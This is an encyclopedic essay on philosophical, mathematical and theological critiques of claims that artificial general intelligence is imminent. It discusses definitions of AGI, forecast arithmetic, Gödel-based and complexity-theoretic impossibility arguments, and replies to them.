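# Philosophical and theological critiques of claims that artificial general intelligence is imminent

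## What "AGI is imminent" claims, and what an objection must show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human cognitive ability across most domains, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text, and their developers usually train them further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Some of these developers believe that AGI is a few years away or already here. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and religious thinkers dispute this for different reasons. Some hold that no machine could ever match the human mind. Others accept that a machine might do whatever people do, but deny that it would understand any of it. Others think the forecasters have misjudged the pace of progress. Whether any of these objections contradicts a forecast depends on what the forecaster means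 by AGI.

### Claims of 2026, and a denial

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI could start, grow and run a billion-dollar technology company. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." The examples in Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’* suggest he had something slight in mind, such as a digital influencer or a novelty app that becomes an instant hit and loses its users after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

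On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. Huang then said again on X that "AGI has arrived", according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*.

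The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects these claims. In a Royal Society keynote posted online in March 2026, he called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" and described the premise that AGI is close as a trillion-dollar bet. R&D World reported his keynote alongside Brockman's and Huang's remarks.

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, and people who say it has arrived disagree about when. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* covers an interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen placed its arrival in early 2026 and credited several companies' models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it came years earlier, with the first LLMs. On 27 November, VentureBeat's *AI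 is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) announced that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", citing mathematical and scientific results that included a reported machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A trade-press article is weak evidence for results of that size, and even if they all hold up, someone still has to specify which threshold they cross.

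### Definitions by performance

A performance definition defines AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. The one with the most money behind it is in OpenAI's charter, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires both breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do that work without a person directing each step. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work is counted by tasks, jobs or wages. It also doesn't exclude physical labour, so a forecaster who considers only desk work will reach an earlier date than one who includes physical work. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the Astra launch.

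Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a measure that would apply equally to a human, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they insist that the definition should not depend on whether the hardware is silicon or neurons. Their formula is

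Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, with the simple ones counting most. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects it but welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many settings. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the measure into a working test is not straightforward. More important for the question of dates, the formula does not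 specify what score counts as human-level, so it cannot establish on its own that AGI has arrived.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of test results, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

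"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that other weightings would be reasonable and that a system could score 90% overall while remembering nothing from one week to the next, so it asks readers to look at the whole profile and not just the total. It also warns against workarounds, such as feeding a model an enormous amount of text at once to make up for its lack of lasting memory. It distinguishes its definition from economic ones, since an iPhone earns billions without being intelligent, and it uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for an AI that replaced nearly all human labour. The paper, written in October 2025, considered a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Its published scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

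Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint, uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only in the family that counts only task performance. It failed against Hendrycks and colleagues' psychological battery, Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", and the researcher François Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The economic family gave no result because there was too little data on how far AI had replaced labour. One person selected the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, the five families disagree about the same systems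 even though all of them define AGI by performance in the broad sense.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how general a system is with how capable it is. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas can date AGI to those early models because they were general. He complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a system is conscious or has a soul.

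### Definitions by understanding

Some philosophers use an understanding definition of general intelligence, which requires that a system grasp meaning, be conscious, or possess an intellect, in addition to performing well. Tim Maudlin defended this view in February 2026 in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about a *Nature* commentary arguing that today's LLMs already have general intelligence. He imagined a look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, he argued, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that intelligence is more than behaviour, and that how a system came to produce its answers is proper evidence about whether it is intelligent. He does not think it matters that the table could never fit in the universe, because his point is about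 the concept of intelligence.

Whether a computer could meet a definition of AGI that requires understanding depends in large part on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and by the other states and behaviour it produces. Pain, for example, is whatever state injury typically causes and that in turn causes distress, wincing and the wish to make it stop. Anything that fills this role is pain, just as anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it runs on springs or quartz. If functionalism is true, a computer could in principle believe or understand. A functionalist can still agree with Maudlin about the look-up table, because the role includes links between inner states and the table has no real links of this kind. The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1978 imagined the population of China linked by radio to copy the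 workings of a brain, with one person for each neuron. The arrangement would fill the role, yet many people find it hard to believe that it would feel anything. Functionalists tend to reply that intuition is a poor guide to such a strange case.

Block's example is most troubling for consciousness, which is distinct from intelligence and understanding. Intelligence, in the performance sense, is success at solving problems and reaching goals. Understanding is a grasp of what one's words and thoughts are about; philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. These can occur separately, since a mouse in pain is presumably conscious but understands little, and a chess engine wins, on most views, without understanding or feeling anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that AI can only ever "simulate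 facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Under a performance definition, he and Brockman could both be right, even though his remark sounds like a rebuke to Brockman.

### Three kinds of objection

An impossibility argument concludes that no computer could ever be an AGI. If it succeeds against AGI in the performance sense, then every forecast, even a cautious one, of when AGI will arrive is wrong.

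The objection from understanding is that even if machines come to do everything people do, they will not understand any of it. This can be true and important, and it might settle whether such a machine deserves trust or moral concern. But it gives no reason to change the predicted date of an AGI defined by performance. If the charter's test is outperforming people at most valuable work, a system that does so passes whether or not it understands the work.

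Critics often use the point about understanding to argue about when AGI will arrive. For it to bear on that question, they must add the premise that some tasks cannot be done without understanding, so performance will stall short of the human level. This premise may be right, and experiments can check it because it is a claim about what machines will fail to do. Adding it turns the objection into one of the other two kinds. The objection becomes an impossibility argument if the barrier applies to every computer, or an argument about timing if it applies only to present designs.

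The timing objection is that AGI is possible but not near. Marcus's denial is blunt, but it is an objection of this kind. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with thirty-two others, and he argues for hybrid systems with specialised parts instead of a single model trained on ever more data. He disputes that LLMs are the route to AGI and that it will arrive soon.

### The arithmetic of a forecast

The impossibility argument and the timing objection lower a forecast in different places:

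P(AGI by year T) = P(attainable) × P(by T, given attainable)

AGI can't arrive by any date if it is unattainable, so the probability that it arrives by a given year is the probability that it is attainable multiplied by the probability that it arrives by then if it is attainable. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 if AGI is attainable. She then reads an argument that AGI is impossible and thinks there is a 25% chance that the argument is sound. If she has no other reason to doubt that AGI is attainable, her overall forecast for 2035 should be 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%.

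That reduction is real, but smaller than the word "impossible" might suggest. At 50% credence in the argument, she should say 30%. To get down to 5%, she would need to be about 92% sure that AGI is impossible, which is a lot of confidence to place in a disputed philosophical argument. The discount is also the same proportion for every year. If she gives 96% for arrival by 2100 assuming AGI is attainable, 25% credence in impossibility lowers that to 72%. A timing objection can lower the estimates for some years much more than others. If Marcus persuades her that present methods will stall, she might cut the conditional figure for 2035 from 60% to 20% and barely change the one for 2100. If she accepts both the 25% and the stall, her estimate for 2035 falls to 15%.

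The rule is easy to misapply. The 60% must be conditional on AGI being attainable, and a forecaster who had already allowed for the chance that it is impossible would count that chance twice by multiplying again (survey wordings also differ on this kind of condition). Both factors must also refer to the same kind of AGI. An argument that machines cannot understand lowers P(attainable) for an AGI that has to understand, but not for one that only has to perform. Someone fully convinced by that argument could consistently give a 60% chance to the performance kind by 2035 and zero to the other.

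### Whether there is a date to forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI will have an identifiable date of arrival. In 2025, when some commentators were already calling OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI, they contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They argue that AGI would have neither property. No particular level of capability marks a break, and a system might satisfy several published definitions while failing badly at ordinary work. Its economic effects would depend on new products, retrained staff and reorganised firms, and those changes took decades with electricity and computing. People care about AGI because of its effects but have to define it by a system's properties, which are only loosely linked to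 those effects. People could therefore identify AGI by its effects only in retrospect, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act.

Brockman nearly concedes the point about hindsight. In remarks that Hindustan Times quotes, he imagines people looking back in a couple of years, asking when AGI was created, and settling on "about this time". The claim that a declaration changes nothing is harder to accept. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever controls the definition of AGI controls when people can say "we have arrived", and that the timing affects company valuations, regulation and contracts that refer to AGI by name.

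None of this makes AGI less likely or more distant. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that a more competent successor to o3 could arguably count as AGI. Their argument is directed at the undefined term in the forecast, since "AGI by 2035" has no probability until someone says what would count. More specific claims do have probabilities, such as "A system scores 100% on the ten-ability battery by 2035" and "AI outperforms people at most paid desk work by 2035". Those two could easily come true many years apart.

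## Mathematical arguments that machines cannot match human intelligence

Several writers have tried to prove mathematically that no machine can match human intelligence, or that nobody could build such a machine in a realistic amount of time. Their arguments rely on three different limits. A task is uncomputable if no program could carry it out, however long it ran. It is intractable if programs for it exist but all of them would take impractically long. In the third case, a fast program exists but nobody can find it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments along these lines in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* and finds that a surprising number are about what a system can learn from data, even when they sound like claims about what no computer could do.

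### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas-Penrose argument

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both so explicit that a computer could check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which states that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

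Gödel showed how to construct such a statement. He assigned code numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about what a system proves. For any formal system F, this let him write a sentence G that means "F does not prove G". If F did prove G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can check proofs by arithmetic. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

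The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism, the thesis that the mind is a machine. He held that a machine is a formal system in physical form, because its construction fixes what it can derive. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning, Lucas argued, can see that the sentence is true. He concluded that no machine can be a complete or adequate model of the mind.

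An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but that would create a different machine with a different unprovable sentence, and Lucas could repeat the argument. In an interview with Simply Charly, he described it as a dialogue between a mind and a machine that supposedly represents it. The mind only has to answer the machine that the mechanist has put forward, not every machine at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas's 1990 description of the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof" rather than a simple knock-down proof that minds are better.

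The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He accepts that the brain is a physical object but thinks it does something no Turing machine can do. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can run any program that an ordinary computer can run. Guerzhoy notes that, on Penrose's view, cognition may still be some other kind of computation. Penrose looked for its source in physics that nobody has yet worked out. If he is right, ordinary computers will never match human mathematicians, though a device that exploited the same physics might.

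### Whether a mind can know that it is consistent

The standard reply comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, one has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So the person has an advantage over the machine only if she knows that the machine is consistent.

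Mathematicians have good grounds to think that elementary arithmetic is consistent. But in Lucas's argument, F is supposed to capture everything that a human mathematician could ever prove. Such a program would be enormous, and nobody could read through it and see that it will never contradict itself. Watching it do sensible mathematics for years would not prove this either. People have been wrong about much simpler systems, including ones they designed. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of logic with a handful of axioms before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction in it.

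Lucas replied that human contradictions are slips, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to prove anything. This reply does little to help his argument, because people can be ready to correct their mistakes without knowing that none remain, and engineers can build a machine that also withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply only that a mathematician cannot be the machine F, know that she is F, and also know that F is consistent. She could still be a machine and not know which one, or know which one and be unable to tell whether it is consistent. Penrose tried to get around this by having the mathematician merely suppose that she is F and reason from there. David Chalmers objected in 1995 that she must still be certain that her own reasoning is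 sound, and that this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose about what his theorem proved. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve by any proof. He favoured the first option, but the consequence he drew from his theorem was only that at least one of the two must be true. Lucas's conclusion requires showing that no such unsolvable problems exist, and nobody has done so.

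Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little bearing on AGI defined by performance. It would show that a machine cannot assert one peculiar sentence about its own proofs. Almost everything that mathematicians publish follows from standard axioms, in proofs that a computer could check, as do the AI results in research mathematics that attracted attention in 2026. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems. A language model that sometimes asserts falsehoods is no more a consistent system than a person is, so the theorem does not limit the true statements it might produce, although not everything it asserts can be trusted.

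### A learning problem and a proof that it is intractable

Lucas and Penrose deny that the mind works like a computer. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that it does, so a machine could in principle reproduce human cognition. They argue that nobody could build such a machine in practice by training it on examples of human behaviour, because finding the right program would take too long.

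They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She can draw examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. Strings of zeros and ones encode both situations and behaviours, and n is the number of digits needed to describe a situation. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, only a smaller set B_s would be human-like in situation s. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A that fits within a memory limit K and satisfies

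Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is what random guessing would score. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if 256 out of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing scores 25%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that scored 25.01% would pass. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

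The other conditions are just as generous. Her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is certain to exist. Real engineers work with messy text from the internet. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower limit on how hard the real task is.

The result is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, as one can check a completed sudoku. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for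 every problem in NP. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts how computer scientists in the early 1970s found that many problems they already considered hopeless were NP-hard, which helped to make NP-hardness a sufficient reason for calling a problem intractable. Most computer scientists believe that no fast methods exist for these problems, but nobody has proved it, and the claim that AI-by-Learning is intractable depends on it.

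The proof that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver is guaranteed that one of these is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

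Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on the puzzle as follows:

1. She feeds the puzzle's samples to her method as if they were human behaviour, with the strings as situations and the single digits as responses.
2. She tests the program that comes out on fresh samples and counts how often it is right.
3. She repeats this a number of times and keeps the best program.
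4. If the best program beats chance by a clear margin, she answers that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

With enough repetitions she would almost always be right, and the whole procedure would be fast. But the puzzle has no fast solution, so she cannot have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind and that present systems are "decoys". They also reject the idea of building a mind one capacity at a time. If engineers could quickly build and combine the parts, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

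### What the theorem covers

The proof requires a method that can learn from any samples the puzzle supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues therefore use D in two senses. They introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. A method might learn human behaviour well but be useless on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. The reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

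The difference matters because some distributions in the wider class are practically impossible to learn and look nothing like human behaviour. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to recover it from the output. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of the game, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything in the wider class, which computer scientists already knew in outline, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the things no fast method can learn.

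Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "AGI" were replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet" throughout the proof, the mathematics would stay the same and the conclusion would be that no computer could feasibly learn to recognise those images. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would prove that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

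A much older result about neural networks has the same limitation. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units can classify a given set of examples correctly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this result concerns the worst case and does not make every practical training problem hard. Engineers routinely train far larger networks.

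Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is unusually open-ended. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts and, with pen and paper, carry out any procedure that a computer can, so perhaps D contains the hard cases after all. Guerzhoy doubts that this repair works. People have little working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they carry out a long procedure, and examples that include those steps are easier to learn from. If the data leave the steps out, the problem can become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but this is hardly a failure of intelligence. He adds that a proof about human behaviour in particular would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour, which nobody has.

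It would also have to allow for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem, but a method can be very good at problems that suit its bias. For example, the network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same local patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. There may be a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved AGI unachievable, not that it is achievable or that such a bias exists.

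The theorem's low passing mark is also awkward for van Rooij and colleagues, who set it low to make the result stronger and say that present AI systems fail to reach it. Nearly all strings of letters are gibberish, so a program that chose its replies at random would almost never produce something a person might write. A chatbot that answers in relevant English does far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that their result concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and they allow that the problem may be solvable for very simple ones. But the theorem does not specify how complex a situation must be before the difficulty appears, and without that it cannot support a claim about the next few decades.

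Human beings also pose a difficulty for arguments of this type, because children acquire human behaviour in a few years, partly by example. They may be able to do this because evolution has prepared their brains for it, but that leaves the question of how evolution found such a brain. Guerzhoy argues that if the physical world cannot feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either the standard assumption about NP-hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Evolution did not have to solve every possible problem or hit a target chosen in advance, so there are other possibilities, but the same can be said of engineers.

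The companion "Conjectura theorems", described in *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), state that a researcher who tries to infer the mind's processes from behaviour also faces an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this makes cognitive science slow, but they think it still makes progress. If worst-case intractability is compatible with partial success in explaining minds, it is hard to see why it should rule out partial success, and eventually much more, in building them.

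### Complex systems and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and hold that AGI is impossible, however much time and hardware its builders have. The paper defends the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. They say that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, in their view, comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment. Such a system keeps evolving, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and behaves differently in different contexts. They believe that mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so nobody will ever have a model that lets a computer reproduce intelligent behaviour.

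The technical part of the argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time along a single path equals the average over all the paths that it might have taken:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Here X(t) is the value of some quantity at time t, and E[X] is its average across all possible paths. When the equation holds, watching one path for long enough shows what is typical of all of them. Otherwise, what an observer sees depends on where the path began and what has happened along it.

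Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes her whole wealth on repeated coin flips. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two factors is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But in a long run of flips, heads and tails come up about equally often, and a head and a tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round, so she will typically lose about 5% a round.

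Both figures are correct. If four gamblers start with $100 each and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two flips, they finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average has risen to $110.25, but three of them have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average over all possible sequences is about $13,000, while a gambler with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52 cents. Only about one gambler in seven is ahead. The average is high because a few extremely lucky people hold nearly all the money, so it is a poor guide to any one gambler's prospects.

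Machine learning depends on a similar kind of average. Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, hoping that this is close to its true error, which is its average error over all the cases it might be given. Statistical theory supports this hope only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If the distributions differ, a low error in training does not guarantee a low error in use. Landgrebe and Smith hold that they always differ where human intelligence is concerned, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, and that no sample of past behaviour, however large, would therefore be adequate.

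The gamble is non-ergodic but still easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it exactly. If one tracks the logarithm of wealth instead of wealth, each flip adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the average of these changes over time converges to their expected value. In an even simpler case, someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then flips it forever. This process is non-ergodic because any one sequence is all heads or all tails, while the average over both is half and half. Yet a learner that has seen a few such sequences can predict the rest of a new one after a single flip.

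Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is a simple case and that its regularity does not carry over to real complex systems. That is fair, but it means that non-ergodicity is not what makes those systems impossible to model. Their argument depends instead on the claim that the systems are too complex, which the equations for ergodicity do not prove.

### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

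Defenders of machine intelligence can also cite theorems. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs that neural networks are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer and enough units stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, then a large enough network could represent it.

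Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. The theorem also applies to a fixed function on a fixed region, whereas the world keeps changing, and it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate.

They are right about training, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* makes the same distinction between representing a function and learning it. Their point about change is weaker, because a rule can stay the same while the situations it applies to change, provided the rule takes the situation into account. A language model's input includes the conversation so far, so the same fixed network gives different replies as the conversation continues. The way a person responds to everything she has experienced so far might likewise be a stable function, even though her experience never repeats. Universal approximation doesn't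 show that AGI is attainable, but it makes it harder to argue that neural networks are the wrong sort of thing to represent intelligent behaviour.

A more ambitious defence starts from physics. The Church-Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had in mind a quantum computer, since an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate a brain, and the simulation would do whatever the brain does.

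Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they cannot reply that the mind is something more than the physical brain. They object instead that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. They also argue that a simulation would require the equations that govern the brain and its exact starting state, and that nobody can measure the state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles along with the environment that affects them. Finally, they say that a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict how an open environment will develop.

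The objection about measurement is strong against attempts to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. It has some independent support in neuroscience. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, notes that researchers have looked for reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour for nearly two centuries with little success, and suggests that complexity may limit what they can find. The suggestion is tentative, and a failure to find such links does not prove that no useful model of the brain is possible.

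The objection about a single path concedes too much, because a person also follows only one path, and nobody expects her to predict the future of an open environment before calling her intelligent. If engineers connected a perfect simulation of her brain to the world, it would talk, plan and work as she does, which would make it an AGI in the performance sense. Landgrebe and Smith's case therefore depends on nobody ever being able to obtain the model, which they say is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. That is a practical obstacle. It could last forever, but one would have to know a good deal about future science to be sure.

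### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and they describe this conclusion as universal. They argue from the premise that a model trained on one distribution is not guaranteed to work on another. The conclusion does not follow from this premise. Students who practise on old exam papers have no guarantee of passing a new one, but many do. By Landgrebe and Smith's standards, all of inanimate nature is a complex system, including the weather. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but their forecasts for tomorrow are good enough to plan around.

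Moving from the missing guarantee to impossibility requires the further premise that intelligent behaviour needs a model of the whole system that produces it in humans. Landgrebe and Smith offer some medical evidence for this premise. Neurological disease and intoxicating drugs can badly damage a person's thinking even though they disturb only part of the brain's working. This shows that a human brain needs its parts, but not that everything intelligent needs the same parts, just as an electric car runs without the fuel pump that a petrol car needs.

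The premise looks doubtful under a performance definition such as Legg and Hutter's. Chess programs beat every human player without a model of a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith would say that chess is a closed game with fixed rules, and success there does prove little about open-ended work. But machine learning has also succeeded where nobody could write down the rules. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, lists translation, computer vision and protein folding among these successes, and suggests that a trained model can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of a complicated process without working out exactly what will happen next. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought people cope in the same way with causes too complex for them to trace.

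Fortnow illustrates this with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a much longer one that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The output has a simple hidden cause, but even a model that learns from it as well as possible will not discover that cause and will treat the output as very nearly random. In one sense, this confirms that learning cannot uncover some processes. But the model still assigns sensible probabilities to outcomes it cannot predict, and people who cope well in a complex world often do no more than that.

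The human brain is again the hardest case for Landgrebe and Smith. They hold that it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and define intelligence as this ability. By their own account, then, a physical system can do what they say no machine will do. People also learn from a finite past and act in a future that differs from it. If the lack of a statistical guarantee made intelligence impossible, it would rule out human intelligence too.

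Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a computer only runs mathematical models, while the brain does not work that way. If they are right about the brain, this is a real difference. But the people who train a neural network do not write down a model of intelligence and program it. They set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and often they cannot explain how the result works. Landgrebe and Smith still count the result as an implicit model, and they deny that such methods could ever capture a complex system as a whole. It remains in dispute whether a network has to capture the whole system to do a person's work, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not settle that question.

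Their worry about changing conditions is stronger as an objection about timing. Most language models stop learning when their training ends, so in new circumstances they rely on what they learned from older data and whatever a user or search tool supplies. The memory scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to models reflect this weakness. If developers find no good way for a system to keep learning on the job, progress could stall well short of human performance in work where conditions keep changing.

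## Philosophical arguments that programs do not understand

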